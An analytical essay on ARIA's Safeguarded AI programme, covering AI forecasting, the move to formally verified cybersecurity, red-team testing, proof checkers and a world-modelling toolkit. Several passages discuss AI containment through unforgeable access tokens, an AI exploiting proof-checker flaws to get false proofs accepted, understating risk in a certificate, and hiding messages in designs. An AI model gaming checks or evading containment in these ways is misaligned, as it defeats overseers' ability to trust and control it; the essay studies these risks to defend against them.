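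Real systems are also much bigger than most of these exercises. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years, according to ARIA, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. In May 2026 ARIA still considered it infeasible with existing tools to extend proofs down through compiled code to the hardware. One reason was that nobody had yet written down precisely what correct behaviour is for many of these lower layers.

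Progress has been more dramatic in mathematics. In July 2024 AlphaProof, a specialised Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A year later, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard with proofs written in prose. Dalrymple was betting that general-purpose models would overtake specialised systems in the same way when he cancelled the specialist team, although a proof-checking kernel cannot check the prose proofs those models wrote.

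AI then improved at research mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems with answers that a computer can check, the best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. That month OpenAI also published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

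Navier–Stokes is about a physical system, but mathematicians and physicists wrote down the equations in the nineteenth century. World-modelling starts with deciding which equations describe the system.

### Were other forecasters surprised too?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups and found that most had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

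Most forecasters on one panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in April. In August 2025 Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. Models passed that score a year early. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

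Most of these forecasts date from 2025, when forecasters knew more than anyone planning a programme in early 2024 could have. If they still guessed too low, Dalrymple plausibly did too. Todd's explanation for the error is also consistent with this. In early 2025, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

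Careful forecasters repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the 50% horizon at the end of the year. Seven weeks later Cotra considered that much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's measured horizon is a working week, or about 40 hours, which was the top of Cotra's central range.

But not everyone was surprised, even by progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Those forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research tasks and fairly close on one of software repairs. They were far off only on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where they predicted 62% and models reached 82%. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, described faster progress than has occurred. Its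 team later estimated that actual progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described.

ARIA's leaders were therefore not alone in expecting slower progress, but someone who took the faster trend seriously in early 2025 could have foreseen most of the developments that changed their minds that autumn.

### What the tests leave open about physical systems

METR's tasks are self-contained, can be scored by a computer, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The agents it tests also do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test.

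Data from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between AI's benchmark results and its performance at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. Faisal reports that Naam found time horizons, at an 80% success rate, of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Benchmark-based estimates for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam got those estimates by converting Epoch index scores into METR horizons, so the exact ratios depend on the conversion. Even a much smaller gap would matter to a grid operator, whose work relies heavily on local knowledge that tests don't include.

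Proving that a program meets its specification is much closer to METR's tasks than to this kind of office work, because the specification is fixed and the checker gives a definite answer. Dalrymple therefore had good grounds for expecting general models to take over that work. The figures for code apply fairly well to proof-writing but poorly to building a world model, which has no such definite answer. The heat-flow test that Jack Clark described is encouraging, but it started from a supplied simulator.

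METR's newest tasks come a little closer to the difficulty, since some require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Models' judgement is improving too. METR rated the evaluation designs produced by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those from models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. ARIA may therefore have no chart like the time-horizon one to show when general models can be relied on to model a power grid.

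## Why did applications move from power grids to cybersecurity?

ARIA moved its applications work to cybersecurity in early 2026 because its leaders thought that mathematical proofs could do more good there, and sooner, than in power grids or drug trials. Their second, stranger reason was that a special, safer way of using very capable AI had lost much of its purpose, because companies were already selling such AI to anyone who wanted it. The first reason is good, but the second has become less convincing since then.

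### The first nine projects

In 2025 ARIA funded nine teams to prepare for using the gatekeeper in particular fields. The gatekeeper didn't exist yet, so the teams had to work out what it would need to guarantee.

One of the teams, SAGEflex, is working on the power grid. Britain will soon have millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, too many for a traditional central control system to manage. The team is studying multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device learns by trial and error to make its own decisions while cooperating with the others. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. SAGEflex set out to develop the safety specifications, test problems and a software platform for comparing solutions.

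Another Oxford team works on AI that helps to run business processes. It uses PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a system is to end up in a given state, based on the probabilities of moving between states. It could calculate, for example, an insurer's chance of paying the same claim twice. HASH, the start-up working on pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of how supply chains operate and looked for the most promising uses of AI in them.

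These were small preparatory projects, and the full-sized ones were to follow in a second phase. ARIA cancelled that phase before inviting any proposals. It let all nine existing projects run to their planned end and said it was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. The others would have to find other funding to turn their models into products.

In the new thesis, Ammann still lists physical systems in energy, transport and medical devices as areas to enter once the tools are more mature. Ammann also asks whether to open another applications call in 2027. The programme ends that year, so any team funded through that call would have only months to work.

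### The hypothesis that ARIA called falsified

ARIA's stranger reason was about access to AI. The first applications plan was meant to demonstrate a new kind of API, the interface through which other software uses a model. An ordinary chat API lets customers ask for anything the company's filters allow, whereas the gatekeeper would supply only verified outputs of an agreed kind, such as a schedule for power stations. When ARIA cancelled the second phase, it wrote that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that companies might not offer open access to high-risk "dual-use" AI, which has both civilian and harmful uses.

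Suppose a model could run a power grid and also help someone attack one. If its developer withholds it to prevent attacks, the grid operator can't use it either. A gatekeeper would let the operator receive verified schedules without giving anyone help with an attack. The developer could then safely earn money from the model, and governments would have a reason to allow it.

Now suppose the developer sells the same model to everyone. The operator can subscribe, but so can the attacker, who then has no reason to go through the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper therefore does little to protect the public from misuse unless the developer restricts direct access to the model.

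ARIA's argument is sound about misuse, and so removes one reason for the work on grids. But the gatekeeper was also supposed to prevent accidents, and the argument doesn't remove that reason. A grid operator who subscribes to a powerful model still has no proof that a controller designed by that model won't cause a blackout. If SAGEflex is right that the lack of guarantees holds operators back, selling better models does not remove the obstacle.

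### Restricted models in 2026

A counterexample came within months, in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws, instead of releasing it publicly. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

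So the hypothesis was not false, because a leading developer did withhold dual-use AI. The evidence ARIA had in early 2026 could show only that companies had released their powerful models so far, not that they would keep doing so as the models became more dangerous.

However, these events do not bring back the case for the original plan. Restrictions at one company don't close the open route if its rivals release comparable models. Anthropic also tried to reduce the danger by limiting who could use a model and filtering what people could do with it, and neither requires a world model or a certificate. The pause may also be short. ARIA's software is not due until autumn 2027, and by then the models Anthropic held back in 2026 may be on general sale.

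ARIA could have claimed only that companies might well release dual-use AI, so a programme ending in 2027 should not depend on them withholding it. This weaker claim would have justified the change of plan almost as well, and the events of 2026 would not have contradicted it.

### Why cybersecurity?

Dalrymple told ARIA in November 2025 that AI was likely to change society sooner than he had thought, so the programme needed results sooner too. Computing offers much faster feedback than most fields. Testers can attack a program as soon as its developers finish it, whereas a clinical trial can take years.

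His leading idea at the time was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to send data over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. The programme could therefore still help protect the grid by securing its communications instead of deciding which power stations should run.

The need was also becoming more urgent. In its call for proposals, ARIA reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

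Ammann thinks defenders should use the same models to find and fix flaws. But she argues in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), an open letter to possible applicants, that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally. Defenders must also install each fix, often on old systems that can't easily be switched off. Each fix removes only one flaw, while a proof can rule out a whole class of them.

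Software is also easier to specify than a power grid. A purely technical attack works by making code do something its designers did not intend. If the designers can define every acceptable behaviour and prove that the code never does anything else, ARIA argues, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". A program's world consists mostly of a programming language and a processor, both designed by people, while a grid depends on the weather. Even so, ARIA points out that a processor's behaviour is typically described only in a prose document hundreds of pages long, which two implementations may interpret differently.

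This makes cybersecurity a more tractable test than the grid, but also a narrower one. Ammann distinguishes the scope of formal methods, meaning the kinds of system they can describe, from their scale, meaning how close verified work gets to real use. The cybersecurity projects will mainly test scale. They could show that AI can write proofs for software that millions of people rely on, but not that anyone can formally specify safety in the physical world, which sceptics doubt.

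The move also meant that delays in ARIA's tooling work need not hold up the application teams. The grid teams would have needed ARIA's new modelling language, whereas security teams can start with existing proof tools, and Ammann invited them to use whatever AI and tools they could get. The drawback is that a security project could succeed without showing that ARIA's own toolkit is useful.

### What earlier proofs achieved, and what they cost

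ARIA's main precedent is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers built formally verified flight-control software, including some for a crewed helicopter, and teams of expert attackers could not break it. One verified component, the operating-system core seL4, keeps programs apart so that an attacker who takes over one can't use it to interfere with the rest.

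Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive around the time the plan changed. Her experience may have made the agency more confident about the new direction, but Dalrymple was proposing the firewall before she started.

Dalrymple's argument about testing implies that the attackers' failure is only weak evidence that the helicopter was secure. HACMS is more convincing because it combined tests with proofs. The proofs covered every input the specification allowed for, and the attackers could look for anything it had left out.

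The obstacle was the labour that proofs required. The seL4 proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that pace, a system of a million lines would need about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because the effort has tended to grow faster than the code. The compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor, also needs a proof, because a faulty compiler can introduce a flaw into a program whose source code is correct. Developing CompCert, a compiler with such a proof, took six person-years.

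ARIA is betting that AI will make such proofs take much less work. Besides the benchmark scores for AI-written proofs, Ammann cites work by the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. Its team used general-purpose AI, with no special training in theorem proving, to write a Lean version of zlib, a compression library found in nearly every computer. The team then proved that compressing a file and decompressing it always returns the original data. The task is more realistic than most benchmark exercises, but the proof covers only the Lean version, not the one computers already run.

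### The May 2026 call

On 20 May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million to test whether AI could make verified security practical on a large scale. It planned to give three to six teams of builders, which it calls blue teams, about £2.5–3.5 million each. It would also pay £2–3 million to one independent red team, which would try to break what the blue teams built. No organisation could do both jobs.

The work runs in eight-week cycles. A building team spends six weeks writing and verifying a component. The testers can watch throughout, and in the seventh week they attack the result and report what they tried. In the eighth week, the building team studies the report and agrees its next target with ARIA. The cycles are short so that teams can choose harder targets as AI improves.

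ARIA expected each building team to have only two to four people. At the pace of the seL4 proof, four people would verify about 160 lines of code in six weeks, so the plan makes sense only if AI does most of the work. The budget reflects this, allowing each team an average of up to £200,000 per cycle for computing. About seven cycles, with short breaks, fit between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so a team could spend £1.4 million on computing, nearly half of a typical award.

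Applicants could choose their own targets, but ARIA wanted software in which a single flaw would expose many other systems. Its examples included programs for logging in to remote servers, the software that encrypts web traffic, and proof checkers. ARIA included proof checkers because an AI that searches relentlessly for proofs may also find errors in the checker and use them to get a false proof accepted.

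Two of the examples, both about AI systems, show how far ARIA had moved from the gatekeeper. One is software that forces everything an AI model produces, including any command it sends to another program, through a fixed series of checks. The proof would show that no output can skip the checks, but not that the checks give the right answer. The gatekeeper was supposed to verify the output itself against a model of the world. The new version is much more feasible but offers a much weaker guarantee.

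### The eight funded projects

ARIA later announced eight projects worth £22 million in total, slightly more than it had planned to spend. ARIA says the goal is proofs for "production-grade software and hardware", and its two example targets are the containment of AI agents and the code on millions of Android devices.

The call gave an example of how containment might work. An AI agent would hold a set of digital tokens, each giving access to one file, tool or website. It could pass tokens to other agents but not forge them. If an attacker tricked an agent that had access only to a calendar, the agent could not send money or read private messages, because it would have no token for either. The proof would cover the software that enforces these limits, so the guarantee would hold even if the agent were badly misaligned.

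ARIA has not reported any results from the eight projects, and it is too early to expect many. A team that started on 1 September, the first date in ARIA's timetable, would have finished one cycle by late October and still been in its second in early December. ARIA has kept the call open for more building teams. The autumn round closed on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. ARIA now reviews applications every quarter and expects to fund only a small number.

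### What a proof can miss

A proof shows that code meets its specification, but the specification may be incomplete. For example, the property that the Lean FRO proved for zlib covers only files that the compressor itself produced. A decompressor also receives damaged files and files from unknown sources, so someone has to notice the gap and write another requirement. Ammann concedes that getting specifications right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

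ARIA has the red team examine the whole case for security, including the specification and its assumptions. This is sensible because the builders can learn from every successful attack. If the checker is sound and the proof is valid, the attack must have exploited something the proof did not cover. ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can look for gaps.

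The red team may have too many systems to test thoroughly, though. ARIA planned for it to work with three to five building teams at a time and to spend one week per cycle attacking their systems. Even if the red team is one of the eight funded projects, there are seven building teams, and more may join.

Other attacks bypass the verified code. ARIA excludes several kinds from its claim, including those that deceive people, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with software before it reaches the user. It estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime, so perfect code would not prevent the other 60–70%. ARIA cites a European Commission estimate that cybercrime cost £5 trillion in 2020, which would make the technical share £1.5–2 trillion. ARIA uses figures like these to value a robust solution at £1 trillion a year or more, but that is the value of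 ending all such attacks everywhere, and eight projects can protect only a few components.

Verified code can still limit the damage from some of the other attacks. If a criminal tricks an employee into giving up a password, a verified access system can't distinguish the criminal from the employee, but it can ensure that the password gives access only to what that employee was allowed to use.

Attackers can also target the software and hardware that a verified component runs on. In ARIA's example of a verified server for encrypted web traffic, the proof would hold only if the operating system and hardware worked correctly. As attackers get better at exploiting those lower layers, a proof about the server alone will give less protection, so ARIA wants later proofs to cover lower layers too.

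None of this helps until somebody installs the software. ARIA prefers components that fit into existing systems without a redesign. If a team has done nothing to bring its work into use within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code. But ARIA can't require other organisations to adopt the work. Ammann's complaint that operators of critical systems are slow to install patches applies at least as much to replacing a whole component. With a verified replacement, though, the operator might have to do this only once for each class of flaw, rather than every time someone finds a new bug.

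## What is the enlarged toolkit supposed to do?

ARIA wants the toolkit to let large numbers of AI agents build mathematical models and prove things about them, while people trust only a small program that checks the proofs. By May 2026 the tooling area was fully funded, including the extra £18 million from the cancelled machine-learning work. By that September two of the smaller tools worked, but the central database was still at an early stage and much of the common modelling language was still theory.

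### From power grids to almost anything

The 2024 toolkit was meant only to provide guarantees for AI that controls cyber-physical systems. In the interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple extended its scope to software and hardware, systems of several AI agents, and "more informal knowledge". He expected AI to carry out longer and longer research tasks on its own, and he wanted people to be able to oversee the process as well as the result. In the new thesis, Ammann adds scientific models, such as those of epidemics, the climate and the economy. Her appendix lists 39 possible uses, from cryptographic libraries to construction schedules.

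The toolkit can't offer the same assurance in all these fields. A proof can establish that a program meets its specification, but nobody can write down the correct output of a climate model in advance, so for scientific models Ammann suggests checking consistency instead of correctness. If one part of an epidemic model assumes that infected people stay at home and another assumes that they commute as usual, a checker could find the contradiction. It would find nothing if both parts wrongly assumed that everyone stays at home. The wider scope therefore includes fields where the tools may provide much less than the "quantitative safety guarantees" of the first thesis.

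### Why an untrusted AI can write the proofs

Proof assistants such as Lean rely on the fact that a proof can be checked mechanically, however much ingenuity it took to find. In the lecture notes *Lean*, Subramanian (2026) describes a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs, and argues that this design suits AI. The AI may guess, make mistakes or try to cheat, because the kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step.

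A small example shows how little there is to check. A machine has four states, numbered 0 to 3. State 0 is safe and final, and state 3 is failure. From state 1 or 2, the machine moves up one state with probability 0.1 and down one with probability 0.9. If it starts in state 1, how likely is it ever to fail?

An engineer could simulate the machine many times and count the failures. An AI could instead offer a barrier certificate, in this case a formula for each state's score:

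V(x) = (9ˣ − 1) / 728

| State | Score | Average score one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (safe) | 0 | the process has ended |
| 1 | 8/728 | 0.1 × 80/728 + 0.9 × 0 = 8/728 |
| 2 | 80/728 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 8/728 = 80/728 |
| 3 (failure) | 1 | the process has ended |

The checker has to confirm that no score is negative, that failure scores 1, and that the average next score from each of states 1 and 2 is no higher than that state's own score. That takes two lines of arithmetic. These conditions bound the risk because the average score over all possible runs starts at 8/728 and never rises. Every failed run has a score of 1 and every other run has a score of at least 0, so the share of runs that have failed can never exceed 8/728, or about 1.1%.

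The checker doesn't have to derive the 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1) or run the machine. If the AI tried to understate the risk by giving state 1 a score of 5/728, the check would fail because the average score one step later would still be 8/728. The checker could then return state 1 as the point where the argument fails.

The checker can't test whether the model's 0.1 probability of moving up matches the real machine. If the real probability is 0.2, the risk of failure from state 1 is 3/63, or about 4.8%, more than four times the certified figure. The checker would still accept the certificate, because the arithmetic is right for the model.

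An engineer who knows only that the probability is at most 0.2 can ask for a more cautious certificate. The score V(x) = (4ˣ − 1)/63 never rises on average for any probability up to 0.2, even if the probability changes at every step, so it guarantees a risk of at most 4.8% without the true value being known. A certificate can deal with Knightian uncertainty in this way, by giving a weaker guarantee that depends on fewer assumptions.

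A power grid has far too many states to list in a table. For such systems, Ammann prefers the neural certificate, which replaces the formula with a trained network. The checker has to show that the score does not rise on average anywhere in a continuous range of voltages, loads and temperatures. One simple method cuts the range into boxes and proves a bound for each. With ten slices per variable, six variables give a million boxes and 20 variables give 10²⁰. So checking can also require too much computation, unless engineers can break the system into parts and verify each separately.

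### How small is the trusted part?

The argument for using untrusted AI assumes that people need to trust only the kernel. But checking every step in the kernel is slow, so people are tempted to bypass it. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a Lean proof that needs a very large computation. In one version, Lean runs the computation as ordinary compiled code and accepts the answer without a kernel check. Anyone relying on that version must also trust the compiler, the runtime and an arithmetic library.

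The researchers demonstrated the danger by using a toy checker and an out-of-date compiled library to get Lean to accept a proof of "False", a statement from which anything follows. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, does not allow proofs that use this shortcut, and the researchers also produced a second proof that uses only the kernel. ARIA wants checking fast enough for fleets of AI agents, so its developers will be tempted to use the shortcut too. An AI that tries millions of routes to an accepted proof is also much more likely than a person to find such a flaw by chance.

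A valid proof can also leave the AI too much choice, so Dalrymple wanted problems with a single solution. He gave The Cognitive Revolution the example of an AI that designs a protective mask. People would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add a ranked list of perhaps 50 tie-breakers, such as the smoothest shape and the most uniform curvature. The AI would have to prove that only one design is best, which would leave it no room to engrave a hidden message. Tasks that people could specify this tightly generate 5–12% of GDP, by Dalrymple's estimate, but they don't include most of what people want from AI.

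### A common language for models

Before anyone can prove something about a system, they have to describe it, and different fields do this in different ways. Engineers use differential equations for the current in a power line, but a switch is either open or closed, the weather is random, and the controller may be a neural network. Specialised languages exist for each. Ammann wants a framework in which people and AI can define and combine such languages, because picking just one would limit what the toolkit could be used for.

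Ammann compares it to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which became the basis for most business databases. The ambition is similarly broad, since the states of a system need not be finite in number, or even describable by a finite list of numbers. She keeps only one restriction, that the space of states must be "σ-compact", meaning that a countable sequence of compact pieces covers it, as the intervals from −1 to 1, −2 to 2 and so on cover the number line.

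To make this possible, the programme is relying on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. Circuits, flowcharts and many other technical diagrams consist of objects connected according to rules, and category theory can treat them alike. The mathematician John Baez gives an example of the possible benefit in *safeguarded ai meeting* (2025). Epidemiologists' modelling software uses Baez's work on joining systems together, which also helped inspire the theory that ARIA chose for the toolkit. Baez had mixed feelings about this, because mathematicians can't easily confine their work to uses they approve of.

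The most concrete product so far is a language based on Petri nets, which represent a process as tokens moving between places. In a model of a delivery firm, each van could be a token that moves from "working" to "broken" and back. The ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026), where the programme's researchers publish working documents, explains how they extend this. Each token carries data, such as the van's age and the time since its last service. The chance of a breakdown in a short time *dt* is then roughly:

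P(breakdown) ≈ λ(x) dt

Here *x* is the van's data and λ is the breakdown rate for a van with that data. Quantities such as wear can also change continuously while the van is working, with random noise if needed. The same language can describe a gas supply chain, a fleet of trucks or a semiconductor factory.

For a simple Petri net, software can visit every state the system could reach and prove, for instance, that there will never be ten broken vans at once. This works only if the number of states is finite, so it fails when a token carries a continuous quantity such as pressure, which can take infinitely many values. The notebook calls the extension of guarantees to continuous and random models "an open research problem". The language can therefore describe the systems the original programme was concerned with, but it cannot yet be used to certify them.

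### A database that checks proofs

Proof assistants mostly store proofs as text files, which suits a person working on one file at a time but suits many AI agents much less well. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), researchers used AI agents to prove that parts of a compression library never access memory they shouldn't. The proofs took so long to check that the team had to modify an existing tool to let an agent confirm a step near the top of a file without running a slow proof further down. Their verification system also calls for one long proof for each function, which made it hard to divide the work.

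This supports Ammann's view that current tools don't suit AI. But the team adapted them well enough to use, so a new platform has to be much better to justify switching.

ARIA's platform is a proof database that the show notes of The Cognitive Revolution call Kolm. Ink & Switch, a research lab helping to build it, spells the name "Coln" in its June 2026 newsletter, *The Buzz Around Backstitch*. The two descriptions match so closely that they almost certainly refer to the same system.

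An ordinary database can refuse an entry that breaks a rule, such as a negative age. In the design Ammann describes, an agent storing a theorem must also supply a proof, and the database refuses the entry if the proof fails. The database checks only what is new, so adding one fact to an enormous model does not require rechecking everything. The rules can also depend on the data. For example, a record for a controller could require a valid certificate for that particular controller.

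Each agent works on its own copy and shares its changes later, an approach known as "local-first". Thousands of agents could then explore different routes to a proof without waiting for one another, and the database would record failed attempts as well as successful ones. When two agents' changes conflict, the database would identify the rule they break instead of just showing the two differing texts. Dalrymple designed for many agents working at once because he expects future gains to come more from "a million geniuses in a data center" than from a single, vastly more intelligent AI.

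He also plans links with Lean in both directions. Lean users would be able to use Kolm in the middle of a proof, and Kolm would be able to import theorems that Lean has already checked. The imports would give Kolm access to a large body of existing work, including new libraries such as *CSLib* for computer science (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026). But Dalrymple said that Kolm would accept Lean's results without rechecking them. A theorem in Kolm could then be false because of a fault in Lean, or because the translation changed its meaning.

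Another project, described in *Eigenius* (2026), takes a more cautious approach. Its database stores the Lean proof itself and runs it through a separate, minimal checker before saving anything. It doesn't translate the proof into the database's own logic, because Lean and that logic have different rules for whether two proofs of the same statement count as equal. *Eigenius* is good evidence that a proof-checking database is feasible, and it shows that ARIA isn't the only one building one.

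### Interfaces for writing and auditing specifications

If AI writes the proofs and a kernel checks them, people can concentrate on the specification and the assumptions. In the four-state example, a reviewer can ignore the formula but needs to ask where the 0.1 came from and what happens if it's wrong. A real model could have thousands of such numbers. Ammann wants interfaces that highlight the most important numbers, search for hidden assumptions and show people cases where a specification permits something they would not want.

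She also wants tools that help people work out what they want. An experienced grid engineer, for example, may know that a certain combination of faults is dangerous without having written it down. The aim is for a small team to direct and audit a much larger number of AI agents.

HASH, the supply-chain start-up, leads this work. Its open-source program Petrinaut lets users draw and simulate the extended Petri nets. An AI assistant helps experts describe their field without leaving out anything important, and explains complicated models that other people or AI systems have built. This makes a model easier to read, but it may not help a reviewer catch a wrong number. A fair test would be to plant errors in a model and count how many of them reviewers find.

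### Whose preferences?

Mathematics can show that a machine has a 1.1% risk of failure, but not whether that risk is acceptable. ARIA funds six teams, with backgrounds that include economics, law and philosophy, to work on questions like this.

Suppose people who live near a plant will accept a risk of 0.5%, and customers who want lower prices will accept 2%. If the limit were the average of the two, each group could shift it in its favour by exaggerating. Ammann wants methods that let people discuss the risks and then combine their preferences, including when they are unsure what they want. The programme's move towards cybersecurity makes this less pressing for now, since almost everyone wants software that keeps attackers out. The problem would become important again if the programme returned to power grids or medicine.

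The same teams' area includes whether others will trust a proof. A regulator needs to know that a certificate applies to the controller in use, not an earlier version. A grid operator may not want to share a detailed map of the grid. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might let the operator keep the map private, but Ammann says such methods still need a lot of adaptation.

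### What has ARIA delivered so far?

The theorists' definition of the modelling languages was meant to be about 300 pages long. Baez wrote in Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025) that David Jaz Myers, Sophie Libkind, Matteo Capucci, Jason Brown and others were due to finish it by September 2026. It is unclear whether they did. ARIA's current list, *Funded projects*, still describes it as an "intended output". Any delay would leave the software teams less time to turn the theory into code before the programme ends in late 2027.

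Baez, who followed the project from outside, also reported that Dalrymple had cut all but a few theory teams off from the main effort, though the teams he cut could continue their own research. The main effort retained a set of basic software for programming with category theory, Myers's general theory of how to build systems from smaller parts, and some example applications. ARIA lists seven of the 22 theory projects as closed. ARIA therefore widened the toolkit's scope and narrowed its theory work at almost the same time. These decisions are compatible because someone has to choose between competing ideas to create a common language.

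Kolm exists only as early code. Dalrymple said in 2026 that it was on GitHub but "very, very early". In June, Ink & Switch still described integration with Lean as an aim, and none of the notebook's three posts up to early September was about the database.

There is also a related project called geolog. Lynch (2026), in *An introduction to the geolog project*, says that several of the programme's researchers are working on it and that it has "some controversial theses". A prototype already runs from the command line. According to Obsidian Systems' *Geolog*, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote practically all of it, including the introduction. The prototype illustrates how quickly AI can now produce such tools, but it is weak evidence of when a dependable version will be ready. It is not clear how geolog relates to Kolm.

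Petrinaut, by contrast, is available to anyone. Its method for checking models comes from a team led by Jade Master, which received £279,000 from ARIA. Master reports in Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI* that this first version uses Monte Carlo optimisation, which relies on random sampling. A failure with a probability of one in a billion would take billions of ordinary simulations to measure, and the notebook describes ways to measure it with far fewer. The result is still an estimate, the kind of evidence Dalrymple originally wanted to replace.

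The other working tool, alifib, does produce proofs. Its developer describes it in the ARIA SgAI Notebook as an experimental language and proof assistant that runs in a web browser. For example, users can start with the letters "abab" and a rule that turns "ab" into "ba". Each time they apply the rule, alifib checks the step and adds it to a diagram, until the letters read "bbaa". The finished diagram is a complete record of the computation and a proof that each step followed the rules. For the sum 57 × (12 + 30), alifib can return the whole calculation as well as the answer, 2,394.

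Alifib is meant to verify what a program did on a particular run. Most proofs are about the program itself, so they don't rule out errors that compilers or hardware can introduce when it runs. Alifib also runs on ordinary hardware, so it doesn't remove this problem completely, but someone else can check the record on a different machine. AI agents can already use alifib, and the kernel treats their steps exactly as it treats a person's. The tool demonstrates the programme's central idea well, though so far only on very small problems.

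### Do small proofs add up to a safe system?

Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, raised the main objection with Dalrymple. Labenz accepted that people can prove narrow facts, for example that one cloud customer's program can't interfere with another's. But he couldn't see how any number of such facts would amount to safety on a large scale, especially if some of the parts were neural networks.

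Part of Dalrymple's reply was "assume-guarantee reasoning", in which engineers prove that each part of a system behaves well as long as its neighbours do, then combine the results. Suppose a battery keeps enough charge in reserve provided that the grid's frequency stays within limits, and the frequency stays within limits provided that the battery has enough charge. Engineers can combine these guarantees without circular reasoning if each relies only on what the other part has done up to the previous moment. Both conditions hold at the start, so both hold a moment later, and so on.

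Another way to combine proofs uses the energy of physical systems. If no component can create energy, the connected system can't either, and its total energy can serve as a single score for the whole. The programme is working on results of this type. Ammann's reading list includes a 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on combining Lyapunov functions, which are scores that show a system will settle down.

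Probabilities are harder to combine. Without further information about how failures are related, the safe method is to add the risks. For 1,000 components with a risk of 1.1% each, the total is 1,100%, which guarantees nothing. Keeping the whole system's risk below one in 10,000, the limit in Dalrymple's original example, would require an average component risk below one in ten million. Engineers can justify a lower total if they can prove that failures are independent or that backups will work, but those are additional claims about the real world.

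Labenz also suspected that a world model only moves the uncertainty elsewhere. Dalrymple answered that the best scientific theories are simple and have survived centuries of testing, and that physicists already understand nature well at the scale of roads, factories and power lines. He said thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists could audit the resulting model with the help of AI. The model would only need to rule things out, for instance by proving that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, and would not have to predict the future in detail.

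That is a good answer about physics, but a model of a power grid is more likely to fail because it leaves out human mistakes than because physicists were wrong about electromagnetism. A contractor might leave a bolt loose, or operators might ignore an alarm that has gone off too often. No simple theory covers such things, so the people who build the model have to think of them.

Dalrymple said that a neural network can propose a solution to a difficult equation, and a checker can easily measure how far the proposal is from satisfying it. But a proposal that nearly satisfies an equation isn't always close to the true solution. In a turbulent flow, tiny errors can grow very quickly, so proving that the proposal is accurate also requires a bound on that growth, which can be the hard part.

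In the rest of his reply, he more modestly suggested that people could verify narrow things that make the world safer, rather than prove that the world is safe. His example was an automated factory that makes protective equipment for use in a pandemic. People would only have to prove that the robots make masks and can't make drones, not anything about viruses. Such a proof is much more plausible than one about a whole society, but people would still have to decide without proof which factories to build and whether masks will be enough.

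## Why did the programme stop counting on international agreement?

The programme's leaders stopped counting on international agreement because they no longer expected it to come before AI became dangerous. In May 2026 Nora Ammann, the new director, made societal resilience the aim instead. She mentions this change in one sentence of her thesis and doesn't argue for it, so most of the explanation has to come from David Dalrymple, who had by then become an adviser.

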